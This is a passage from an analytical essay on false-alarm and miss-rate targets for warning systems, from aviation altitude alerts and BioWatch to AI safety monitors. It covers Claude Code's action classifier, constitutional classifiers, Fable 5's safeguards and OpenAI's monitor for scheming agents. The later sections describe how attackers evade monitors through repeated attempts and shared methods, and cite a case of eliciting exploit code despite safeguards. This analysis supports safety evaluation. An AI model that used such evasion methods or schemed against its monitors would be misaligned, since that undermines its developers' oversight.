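Minimum safe altitude warning is a program in the air traffic control radar. It compares each aircraft's altitude with the lowest safe altitude for that area and alerts the controller if the aircraft is too low or soon will be. The controller must then tell the pilots. At Guam, the program originally covered everything within 55 nautical miles (102 km) of the radar. It gave many nuisance alarms, so in March 1993 Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) staff prepared a version that excluded everything within 54 nautical miles, leaving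 a ring one nautical mile wide, less than 4% of the original area. The new version went into use in February 1995.

NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) describes this as a deliberate change that the local staff, the regional office and the FAA's technical centre reportedly agreed on as a temporary measure. Nobody wrote the agreement down. NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the full accident report, traces how it became permanent:

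- In July 1995 FAA inspectors noted that the warning was switched off, but recorded this only for information because the agency had no policy on how to run the system.
- In April 1996 the staff installed new software with the same 54-mile gap.
- In April 1997 the inspectors came back, and their report did not mention the gap at all.

The FAA had already been warned about such gaps in 1989, when an airliner approaching Kansas City struck electric cables inside an area where the FAA had switched off the alerts to reduce false ones. The NTSB asked the agency to keep these areas as small as possible. The FAA issued guidance, which the NTSB accepted as sufficient in January 1994. In the same month, the FAA's technical centre delivered the modified software to Guam.

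After the crash, investigators ran the flight's radar data through the original settings and found that the controller would have seen and heard an alert 64 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that this was enough time for him to call the airport's control tower, for the tower to call the crew, and for the crew to climb.

This estimate depends on three people acting promptly. If each had a 90% chance of doing so, the alert would have had about a 73% chance of saving the aircraft. The controller was talking to a colleague at another centre when the alert would have sounded, and he was not watching the flight as the rules required. A second radar display showed a low-altitude warning six seconds before the crash, but he did not notice it. A loud alarm a minute earlier would have been much harder to overlook. The crew might still not have acted promptly, because the captain had not reacted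 to the aircraft's own ground-proximity warnings. The NTSB named the crew's errors as the probable cause, and listed the captain's fatigue, poor training and the disabled warning system as contributing factors.

The FAA restored the system 17 days after the crash, having adjusted its settings to reduce false alerts. Controllers then had about 18 nuisance alarms a day, or one every 80 minutes. This is well below the six an hour given as acceptable for a plant operator in the industrial guides, though a controller has other alarms to deal with as well. The NTSB's reports give no count of nuisance alarms before 1995, so it is unclear how much the new settings reduced them, but they evidently made the system usable. Staff at Guam had earlier suppressed almost all the alarms because there were too many, although adjusting the settings took less than three weeks.

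Part of the explanation is that there were no written guidelines for choosing the system's settings at each site, as an FAA review found in September 1997. Controllers also disagreed about who had the authority to change the settings. At one control tower and one radar facility, staff had entered heights above the ground where the program expected heights above sea level, so every limit was hundreds of feet too low. This error would have reduced nuisance alarms, giving staff less reason to look for it.

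### A warning system that got better information

The warnings that the captain did not react to came from a separate alarm inside the aircraft. The FAA first required large US airlines to fit ground-proximity warning systems in 1974. The early type uses a radio altimeter to measure the aircraft's height above the ground directly below, and calculates how fast that height is decreasing. It cannot detect terrain ahead, so its warning comes too late to be useful if the aircraft is approaching a steep cliff.

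The NTSB summarises a 1996 government study that examined nine crashes in detail. The early type of warning system should have prevented four of them. The unit was disconnected or faulty in two of those four, and in the other two the crew did not respond decisively to its warning. The NTSB does not explain the disconnections in its summary, so they are not evidence that nuisance warnings had annoyed the crews.

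A later type compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. The study estimated that it would have given more warning than the early type in all nine crashes, and over 20 seconds more in seven of them. The early type was assumed to give 12 to 15 seconds. Because the map adds information, it avoids many of the extra alarms over harmless hills that a lower threshold would have caused.

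### Alarms that operators silence

Operators can disable an alarm much faster than an agency can. Cazares, citing a newspaper report, describes a false alarm in 2006 from the radar system that warns of ground collisions at Los Angeles International Airport. Controllers responded by turning off the system's sound. Two days later, a turboprop taking off narrowly missed a regional jet, the airport's closest call on the ground in two years.

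The sequence of events suggests, but does not prove, that the false alarm nearly caused a collision. The sound might have come too late to help, or the controllers might have been watching the runway anyway. Cazares's account does not give the system's usual false-alarm rate or the limit its designers had aimed for. A single false alarm seems like little reason for such a reaction, so there may have been many before it.

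Cazares gives two other cases, both from 1987. On a US warship off Bahrain, somebody had turned off an audible radar alarm because the beeping bothered him. The system still flashed a sign when an Iraqi jet approached, but the operator was looking the other way, and the attack killed 37 sailors. Near Baltimore, an Amtrak crash killed 15 people, and investigators found that someone had wrapped tape around the warning whistle in the cab.

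Cazares presents all three as the result of false alarms, but the train crews' reported complaint was that the whistle was annoying. They might still have taped over it if it had been perfectly accurate. Volume and repetition should have their own limits, and both are much easier to change than a false-positive rate.

In the Los Angeles and Bahrain cases, the display kept working after someone had turned off the sound, which makes this kind of failure hard to notice. A test of the detector would have found nothing wrong, even though its warnings now reached only people who happened to be looking at the display. A better design lets operators stop the noise without disabling the alarm. In 1997 the NTSB asked the FAA to let controllers briefly mute altitude alerts on its next generation of radar displays, and to have the computer record each time they did so. The FAA replied that a key would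 silence the sound while the alert stayed on the screen until the aircraft was no longer too low, and that the system would log every case in which someone switched alerts off.

Such a log is useful even if nobody misuses the key. If it shows controllers muting 40 alerts a day at one facility and two at another, a manager can see which facility's settings need work before anyone is tempted to switch the whole system off.

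### BioWatch and its cancelled replacement

BioWatch, which the US Department of Homeland Security began in 2003, samples the air in more than 30 cities for germs that terrorists might release. Staff take filters from the samplers to a laboratory, which tests them for the DNA of dangerous organisms. The process takes 12 to 36 hours.

The US Government Accountability Office counted 149 false positives between 2003 and 2014, according to the American radio station WRVO (2015). That is about one a month, or one every two to three years for each city. Whether that is too many depends on what officials do after each one. Repeating a laboratory test costs little, but giving antibiotics to a whole district would be expensive and alarming.

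It also depends on whether the 149 alerts were false, since officials did not count detections of harmless organisms as false positives. A harmless bacterium can share stretches of DNA with a dangerous relative, and a test that looks for one of those stretches will detect both. An alert set off by the harmless one is true if the event is defined as the presence of that DNA in the air, but false if it is defined as the release of a weapon. City health officials have to act on whether somebody has released a weapon, so the second definition is better for judging the programme. The first is still useful to a laboratory checking whether its chemistry works.

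A more serious problem was that the Department of Homeland Security could not show what protection BioWatch provided in return for its false alerts. In GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015), department officials say that the system can detect an attack large enough to cause 10,000 casualties. But the department had never worked out how well the samplers and laboratories would have to perform to do this, so it had no standard to compare its test results with. The tests took place in chambers or used harmless substitutes, because nobody can release live anthrax in a city. GAO also found that the department's computer models did not use the test results. The San Diego Reader quotes a 2012 investigation in which scientists warned that an attack could infect thousands of people at concentrations too low to trigger the system.

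The postal anthrax detectors had the opposite record, with no false positives in eight million tests, but their detection rate was just as uncertain.

From 2008 the department tried to replace the manual system with an automated one, Gen-3, that would analyse the air inside the sampler in less than six hours. Faster analysis allows more frequent testing, which can increase false alarms. Suppose the manual system tests each sampler once a day and an automated one tests it every six hours. At the same false-positive rate per test, the automated system would produce four times as many false alerts, or about 50 a year instead of 12. To keep the number the same, its false-positive rate per test would have to be a quarter of the manual system's.

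Two offices in the department could not agree on how to measure the new system's detection either. DomPrep, a magazine on emergency preparedness, reports that one asked for the probability of detecting an attack and the other for the fraction of the population covered. The two measures can differ widely. If nine of ten possible attacks would expose 100 people each and the tenth would expose 100,000, a system that detects only the largest has a 10% chance of detecting an attack picked at random, but covers 99% of the people exposed.

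The department cancelled Gen-3 on 29 April 2014, according to a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2014). Federal News Network reports that the estimated cost had risen from $2.1 billion to $5.8 billion, although the department had spent only $61 million. GAO mentions testing difficulties and a study that the department took to show too little benefit for the price. Neither account gives false alarms as the reason for the decision, though GAO lists them among the problems any future automated detector would have to solve.

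The BioWatch programme kept its existing manual system, which had produced 149 false positives, and cancelled a planned replacement that had never gone into service. GAO recommended that the Department of Homeland Security buy no upgrades until it had established what the existing system could do, and the department broadly agreed. The department had also adjusted the manual system to reduce false positives. BioWatch shows that a bad false-alarm record doesn't always lead to a system's withdrawal. A public agency may find it easier to cancel a future purchase than to tell 30 cities that it is removing their protection.

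### ShakeAlert after a false earthquake

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey (USGS) earthquake early-warning system, reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. Phones as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area, about 180 miles from the supposed epicentre, received instructions to take cover, according to a Reuters report in Aletihad. USGS quickly cancelled the alert.

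USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) preliminarily attributes the false alert to false readings from five seismometers, which the system had combined. Three of the readings came from a fault in the communications between Reno and the processing centres, one from a broken seismometer, and one from local noise in a town. Software that should have filtered out such signals did not stop them.

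Three of the five stations shared a single fault, so the five together gave weaker confirmation than their number suggests. Suppose that each kind of fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in a given period. The probability of five independent faults coinciding is 1 in 10¹⁵. If one fault can affect three stations, only three faults have to coincide, and the probability rises to 1 in 10⁹, a million times higher. One way to allow for this would be to count communication links as well as stations.

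USGS kept the system running while it looked for a remedy. In January 2026 it was working on changes to how the software recognises false signals. It intended to keep the requirement for very fast detection, which rules out the simplest remedy of waiting for more stations to report.

Keeping ShakeAlert in service was reasonable. Most people who received the alert lost only a few seconds taking cover, and studies of earthquake alerts suggest that people who lose so little do best with a low alert threshold, even if most alerts are false. One false alert is also weak evidence of the long-run rate. If false alerts occur independently, a single one in several years is consistent with an average of almost none to more than five over the same period. The political effects were greater than the practical ones. Graff (2025), in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was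 Sent*, reports that members of Congress from California asked for an explanation within about a week.

Whether this was the first false alert depends on the definition. Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, told KQED that it was the first "through and through" false alert, but that earlier alerts had gone to more people than they should have. USGS's count of one includes only alerts for earthquakes that did not happen. The count would be higher if it included alerts for real earthquakes that reached people who felt nothing and so were warned unnecessarily.

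### What the targets left out

No account of these systems gives a false-alarm limit that would have revealed the trouble in advance. The table lists the limit each account does give and what a more useful target might have included.

| System | Limit on false alarms beforehand | What a useful target would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago detectors | No confusion with other gases | Silence at the carbon monoxide levels of polluted city air, lasting for days |
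| Guam altitude warning | No written policy | Nuisance alarms per day, and the largest area and longest time for which staff may switch it off |
| BioWatch | None that the test results could be compared with | False alerts per city per year, with a rule for harmless relatives |
| ShakeAlert | None in USGS's explanation | False alerts per year, with tests that include shared communication faults |

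The Chicago detectors and ShakeAlert failed in conditions that their tests or safeguards had not covered well enough. Both conditions were foreseeable, since cities have smog and data links break. A tester could have placed 100 detectors in ordinary homes for a winter, or fed recordings of faulty data links into the earthquake software. Neither test would have been expensive compared with thousands of emergency calls or a false alert to several cities.

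At Guam, and perhaps at Los Angeles, the lack of an easy way to adjust the system did more harm than the false alarms. If the only control is an on-off switch, a tired operator will eventually turn the system off. A system therefore needs an intermediate setting, a named person who may change it, and an expiry date for any temporary change. With a 90-day expiry at Guam, somebody would have had to reconsider the gap ten times before the crash.

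The change at Guam is also hard to class as either withdrawal by an owner or disabling by operators, because local staff wanted it, but the regional office approved it and the technical centre wrote the software. It still had the main fault of a private decision, because the people who depended on the warning did not know it had gone. At Aspen, Colorado, the FAA had taken the same kind of warning out of service because the mountains set off so many false alerts, but it says it told pilots. Inspectors at Guam recorded that pilots there had received a notice too, but neither the NTSB nor the FAA could find one.

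### What case histories leave out

Investigators write reports about accidents and scandals, so their reports alone don't show how often silencing an alarm leads to disaster. If operators at 1,000 sites silence an alarm, and each site then has a 1 in 500 chance each year of an accident that the alarm would have prevented, about two accidents will happen each year. Investigators will find a silenced alarm in both. A reader who saw only those reports could not tell this risk from one where silencing an alarm nearly always led to disaster.

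The review after the Guam crash is unusual because it looked at sites that had not had an accident. NTSB reports that the FAA checked all 192 altitude-warning programs then in service and found all but two working properly, which suggests Guam was exceptional. According to NTSB's chronology, however, FAA test flights at 23 sites found an area at Florence, South Carolina, where the warning was switched off without anyone knowing. If those 23 sites were typical, the share of sites with an unnoticed gap could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 22%.

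Histories of false alarms also include little about the people a system has saved. In the calls that Bizovi and colleagues studied, crews took 11 readings above 100 ppm, a level at which the standard required an alarm within 90 minutes. Some of those households may have been saved by the same kind of detector that the city was complaining about. According to the 1996 crash study, the early ground-proximity alarm played a significant part in reducing crashes of this type since 1975. That benefit appears only in accident statistics, because there is no crash to investigate when a crew pulls up in time.

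## False-alarm targets for monitors of AI systems

While a smoke alarm can only sound, an AI monitor can warn the AI system it monitors, block one action, pass the case to a slower check, send the request to a less capable model, or alert a person. The harm from a false positive depends on the response, so a false-positive rate that would make one monitor unusable may hardly matter for another.

### What a false positive costs

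Suppose an AI agent is about to make a mistake that would take 100 hours of work to repair, and any response in the table would prevent it. Under the cost rule for setting thresholds, a response is worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds the loss from a false positive divided by the loss the response would prevent.

| Response | Cost of a false positive | Worthwhile if the chance of danger is above |
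|---|---|---|
| Run a second automated check | 1 second | 1 in 360,000 |
| Block the action and let the agent try another way | 30 seconds | 1 in 12,000 |
| Ask a person to investigate | 10 minutes | 1 in 600 |
| Stop the agent until its user returns | 2 hours | 1 in 50 |

The times are invented, but real ones could easily differ by as much. A developer who used the same threshold for every response would either stop far too many harmless tasks or run far too few second checks.

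Less disruptive responses may also prevent less harm. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, scans the web pages and files it reads for planted instructions. If the scan finds something suspicious, the agent receives a warning along with the text. A false positive does little harm because the agent can still use the page, but the agent can also disregard a correct warning. If a warning prevents the harm only half the time, the danger has to be twice as likely to justify the warning as it would if the warning always worked.

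Sending a request to a weaker model may make no difference to a user with a simple question, but a researcher who needs the stronger model may get a much worse answer. Alerting a person takes staff time and somewhat reduces the user's privacy, since that person then reads a conversation the user may have expected nobody to see.

### Blocking a coding agent's actions

In auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, Claude Code can read files and edit those in the current project without a check. A classifier examines most other actions, such as system commands and web requests, before they run. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about it at length and makes the final decision. Anthropic tested both stages on actions from its own employees' work and on artificial attempts to steal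 data:

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real dangerous actions missed (of 52) | Artificial data thefts missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the harmless actions that the first had flagged, along with about 11% of the real dangerous ones.

The false-positive rate of 0.4% is based on about 40 blocked actions, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%. The miss rate of 17% is based on nine missed actions out of 52, which gives an interval of about 8% to 30%. A company considering auto mode therefore knows fairly well how often auto mode will interrupt harmless work, but not whether it will miss one dangerous action in 12 or nearly one in three.

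The first stage's 6.6% miss rate does not match a whole number of cases, since three misses out of 52 would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic does not explain the figure, but it might be an average over several runs, because a language model can judge the same case differently each time. The discrepancy matters little for the complete system, whose 17% does match a whole number of cases.

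Two facts suggest that the true miss rate is higher than 17%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had rejected the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first stage, which tends to make results look better than they would on new cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the shared record of earlier changes.

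Even so, a 17% miss rate is far lower than that of the paid testers, who missed 86% of dangerous commands when approving them by hand. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for changes to critical systems.

At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent has about a 33% chance of at least one false block in 100 checked actions, if errors are independent. Anthropic does not specify whether the 10,000 test actions included file reads and other actions that never reach the classifier. If half of the test actions never reached it, the rate per checked action would rise to about 0.8%, and the chance of at least one false block in 100 checked actions would rise to about 55%.

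After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach, so a false positive usually leads to only one extra attempt. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user what to do, or ends the process if no user is present. An agent doing nothing wrong would reach 20 blocks after about 235 checked actions with the first stage alone, or about 5,000 with both stages.

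An agent's second attempt often resembles its first, so one false block makes another more likely. Three in a row would almost never happen if errors were independent, but if each retry had a 50% chance of another false block, a quarter of initial false blocks would lead to three in a row and stop the agent. A developer should therefore count interrupted tasks as well as blocked actions.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had lowered the classifier's miss rate. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of coding work and shared a set of successful ones with Anthropic, which changed the classifier in response. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12%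 to 7%. Most of the changes gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public, which could reduce both misses and false alarms. But Anthropic published no new false-positive rate, so the classifier may also be blocking more harmless actions.

The same announcement reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, which uses auto mode, include a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The figure cannot show this, because at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with only 26 checked actions, all harmless, has a 10% chance of containing a block.

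### Refusing dangerous questions

Chatbot developers use similar classifiers to stop people from obtaining instructions for weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version built at Anthropic. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, and had language models generate training examples from it. The classifiers check both the user's request and the chatbot's answer.

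An early prototype of the classifiers refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it useless as a product. For a later version, Sharma and colleagues set false-positive ceilings on three collections of test questions, the strictest of which allowed an increase of half a percentage point. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those ceilings. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Because that count is small, the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

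*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage successor. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the chatbot's internal activations, which takes almost no compute to run. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a language model trained as a classifier, and the system combines the two scores. In a one-month trial on real traffic from December 2025, the system's refusal rate was 0.05%. If the system had refused every exchange the probe flagged, it would have refused about one in 18.

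Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. The two figures are not comparable:

- The 0.38 points came from classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. With rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Sharma and colleagues' improved classifiers refused about 1.74% of traffic.
- The older test counted conversations and the newer one counted queries. A conversation of eight queries, each with an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, has about a 0.4% chance of containing at least one refusal.
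- Cunningham and colleagues also built their own version of the older design, and it refused 0.073% of production traffic. Against that baseline, the drop is about a third.

Two intermediate designs had even lower refusal rates, at 0.036% and 0.038%. The final system refuses slightly more often than they did, but it uses much less computation and, in testing, allowed fewer successful attacks. The 87% figure does not show this trade-off, which may be a good one.

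The 0.05% also includes correct refusals, so the false-positive rate may be lower. Somebody who sends 20 ordinary queries a day would see a refusal about once in 100 days, which few people would find troublesome. However, Sharma and colleagues found a larger increase in false positives on questions about chemistry. If 1% of all queries concerned chemistry or biology and all the refusals fell on them, 5% of those queries would be refused. A student who asked 20 of them a day would then get about one refusal a day. A limit on the rate for scientific questions would protect such users better than a limit on the overall rate.

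Refusal rates measured on public data are only a rough guide to rates on production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set two of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%.

### Claude Fable 5's wide safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model, on 9 June 2026. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic deliberately set the model's classifiers to flag many requests that were probably harmless. It called this a "safety margin" and made it much wider than for earlier models. The margin covered cybersecurity, and at launch the classifiers also blocked almost all questions about biology.

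Anthropic could consider such a wide margin because a flagged request usually goes to an older model instead of getting no answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes this "fallback". The user sees a notice, and the older model handles the rest of the conversation until the user switches back. One false positive can therefore affect many later questions. Switching back may not help for long, because the original request remains in the conversation and can set off the classifier again. The checks also cover files and search results, so text that the user did not write can cause a fallback.

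Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone. The controls followed a reported miss, not complaints about false alarms. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

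This was a miss if the classifiers are supposed to detect any request for help in finding software flaws, but not if they are supposed to detect requests for abilities that only the most advanced models have. Anthropic found that several less capable models could produce the same results, and argued that the request fell inside the safety margin, where harm was very unlikely.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, so it gives little information about the miss rate for others. The company acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, but doesn't say how many more. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

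Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a new classifier cut biology fallbacks, in which a request goes to another model, by about 85% in testing. With advice from outside experts, the company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained it. Fable 5 could now answer many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, but professional research on viruses and toxins still went to another model.

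Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and sensitive research, but published no miss rate for either version, so it is unclear whether the 85% drop in fallbacks came with more misses. Suppose the old classifier caused 100 fallbacks, ten of them correct, and the new one causes 15. If the new one still catches all ten dangerous requests, false positives have fallen from 90 to five. If it catches only five, false positives have fallen from 90 to ten, and half of the dangerous requests the old classifier caught now get through. Retraining with more detailed rules could well have produced a better detector, but raising the threshold would also have reduced fallbacks.

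### Alerting staff about internal agents

OpenAI uses a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to monitor the coding agents its own staff use (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). The model reads each session, including the agent's internal reasoning and the commands it ran, within 30 minutes of the session's end. It assigns a category and a severity level, and staff are alerted only to suspicious cases.

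Over five months, the monitor examined tens of millions of trajectories, which are records of an agent's actions. About 1,000 conversations, or fewer than one in 10,000, triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of these came from OpenAI's deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. No real conversation triggered the highest level of alert, which OpenAI reserves for rarer and more serious cases, such as an agent scheming against its developers.

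If each alert took ten minutes to check, all 1,000 would take about 170 hours, or less than one working day a week. Ten times as many alerts would occupy about two full-time reviewers. If each alert took a full day to investigate, even the current 1,000 would need about nine people. Tarre does not give the time per alert or the share of alerts that were false, so the figures do not show whether OpenAI could handle the extra alerts from a lower threshold.

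OpenAI also acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on real work. It reports that the monitor flagged every case that employees had separately reported. This is useful evidence, but its strength depends on how many such cases there were. If there were 20, the monitor could still miss up to about 14% of cases of that kind. Employees also report only what they notice, and the monitor may do worse on behaviour they overlook.

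The absence of any alert at the highest level is even weaker evidence, because a monitor that could not detect scheming would produce the same result. Random checks of unflagged sessions could also miss rare misbehaviour. If reviewers read 30,000 of these sessions and found nothing wrong, the true rate of missed misbehaviour could still, by the rule of three, be one in 10,000, or about 2,000 cases in 20 million sessions. OpenAI would learn more by planting known misbehaviour in test sessions and counting how much of it the monitor detects.

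Tarre estimates that the monitor does not cover less than 0.1% of the agents' work. Out of 20 million sessions, up to 20,000 could go unmonitored, which is 20 times the number of moderate alerts. These sessions mostly run on unusual or local set-ups, so they may differ from the rest.

The published figures for these four monitors use different units, and only auto mode's include a false-positive rate and a miss rate for the same version:

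| Monitor | Unit | Published alarm rate | Published miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | Action | 0.4% of harmless actions | 17% of 52 real cases |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Query | 0.05% of all queries | None for real use |
| Fable 5's biology classifier | Fallback | 85% fewer than before, with no starting rate | None |
| OpenAI's internal monitor | Trajectory | Under 0.01%, true and false together | None |

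### An alarm has to come in time

OpenAI's monitor can help staff investigate an agent that has deleted a database, but it cannot prevent the deletion because it reviews the session afterwards. Auto mode checks each action before it runs, which adds a short delay but means that every correct alarm comes in time to stop the action. OpenAI hopes a faster version of its monitor could eventually check actions before they run.

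A quick detector is not enough if the response is slow. During attack tests of the constitutional classifiers, one tester seemed to have defeated the system completely. Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a programming error. The classifier had correctly flagged the answer, but the system still released up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text, together roughly 100 words) afterward.

A standard detection rate does not measure how early an alarm comes. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that read an agent's work step by step and predict whether it will fail at its task. It set every threshold to target false alarms on at most 10% of successful runs. The table compares three monitors on TerminalBench, a benchmark of computer tasks that take agents about 37 steps on average. The third column gives the average share of a failed run that remained at the first alert,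 counting failed runs with no alert as zero.

| Monitor | Failed runs with an alert before the last step | Share of the run remaining | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older statistical method | 100% | 4% | 7% |
| PrefixGuard, predicting failure within three steps | 96% | 22% | 10% |
| PrefixGuard, predicting failure at any time | 88% | 62% | 11% |

The older method has the best detection and false-alarm rates, but its alerts came only one or two steps before the end of a typical run. PrefixGuard's alerts came about eight steps before the end when it predicted failure within three steps, and about 23 when it predicted failure at any time. (An alert can come earlier than the prediction period because the monitor is sometimes wrong about when the run will end.) One step's notice may be enough for an automatic stop. But if a person needs ten steps' notice to read the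 record and intervene, the version that predicts failure at any time is probably the most useful, even though it has the lowest detection rate.

A target for such a monitor should therefore include a deadline, such as detecting 80% of failures with at least ten steps left. The deadline should depend on how long the response takes. These benchmarks measure failure at ordinary tasks, so the figures do not show how early a monitor could detect an agent doing something harmful.

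The 10% ceiling also kept some monitors from raising any alerts. Huang and colleagues trained, for comparison, 48 versions of a simpler monitor that sorts an agent's progress into a small number of states and gives each state a risk score. With the threshold set to meet the 10% ceiling, 25 of the 48 raised no alert in any test run, similar to the monitor in Gao's audit that missed all 38 unsafe cases.

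A monitor closely related to PrefixGuard's main version produced scores that were too coarse for the false-alarm ceiling. On one benchmark, the researchers set the threshold using 136 successful runs, of which at most 12 could trigger an alarm. At least 15 of those runs shared the highest possible score, so a threshold at that score would have exceeded the ceiling, and with any higher threshold the monitor could never raise an alarm. PrefixGuard's main version gave nearly every run a different score, so its threshold could fall between them. Adding a minimum detection rate to the target would immediately expose a monitor that never raises an alarm.

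### When people try to get past the monitor

Unlike a fire, a person who wants forbidden help from an AI system can learn from failed attempts and keep trying until something works, so a monitor's past miss rate is a poor guide to its future performance. In one test by Cunningham and colleagues, about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded attack attempts succeeded against a probe used alone. If every new attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts. Real attackers may do better, because they can drop what fails and build on what works. They can also share a successful method, and the monitor may then miss nearly every attempt that uses it.

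Developers also measure how hard it is to find a weakness. Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to attack their final system. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,700 hours, the testers found one serious weakness, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because at the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The researchers also changed the payments and some questions between the two tests.

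The result also depends on who does the testing. The paid testers found no method that worked on every target question against an intermediate version of the system, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. A company that relies only on its usual testers may therefore overestimate how safe its monitor is.

Developers can also limit how often somebody may try to get past a monitor. Auto mode does this for an agent under an attacker's control by setting a limit of three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. For Fable 5, Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before any answer appears, to disrupt coordinated attacks. This makes each attempt more expensive, but it also makes innocent users pay for false positives. Anthropic applies the charge to biology, attempts to copy the model's abilities and some work on building advanced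 AI, where it reports its lowest false-positive rates. It does not charge for these blocks in other categories, such as cybersecurity. Anthropic has not published the false-positive rates.

False-positive rates usually stay valid longer than miss rates, because harmless users have no reason to look for requests that set off the monitor. A change in ordinary use also shows up in the daily number of alarms, whereas a new method of attack may not. The company therefore needs to repeat its attack tests even when the model and the monitor haven't changed. It also needs to measure false positives again after every fix, since Fable 5's repaired classifier blocked one attack technique but also blocked more harmless programming requests.

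## Tripwires that trigger a pause or new safeguards for AI

An alarm from an AI monitor usually affects one action or conversation, but a tripwire can stop a company from training or releasing its best model for weeks. The word "tripwire" refers to two devices, and setting targets for each raises different problems.

### Automatic checks and capability thresholds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "tripwire" for an automatic check that shuts down a running AI system when it detects signs of danger. Claude Code's limit of three blocked actions in a row is a mild version. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a stricter one for training and testing its most capable models. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. OpenAI aims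 to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the flag is a false positive, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't.

If ten such flags come in a month, all false, and staff can clear eight in time, they pause two harmless runs. With the opposite default they would pause none, but a real break-in would continue whenever staff needed more than half an hour to confirm it. Even under OpenAI's rule, an agent could keep working for about an hour after the monitor first detected something. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

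The other kind of tripwire is a capability threshold. A developer commits in advance to have certain safeguards in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, and to delay the model if they are not. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, calls this an "if-then commitment" in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024). In his main example, the tripwire is a model that could give a malicious person a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The developer of such a model must reliably prevent users from getting this advice and terrorists from stealing the model. A developer that can't do both should not even store it.

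Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggests choosing thresholds for dangers that are plausible, fairly near, and capable of causing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The safeguards should also be hard to build, because a developer can add easy ones without waiting for a tripwire. The description of the threshold should be specific enough to guide "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. In one such test, the model would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon that the tripwire covers.

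### Why these targets are harder to set

A company can measure a monitor's false-positive rate by running it on thousands of harmless sessions, but a capability threshold produces only one decision per model. Even after 12 such decisions without a false alarm, the threshold's true false-positive rate could be as high as 22%.

The company might not know whether an alarm was false, either. If it adds safeguards and no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked or the model may never have been dangerous. For the same reason, nobody knows what share of new models have a given dangerous ability (the base rate).

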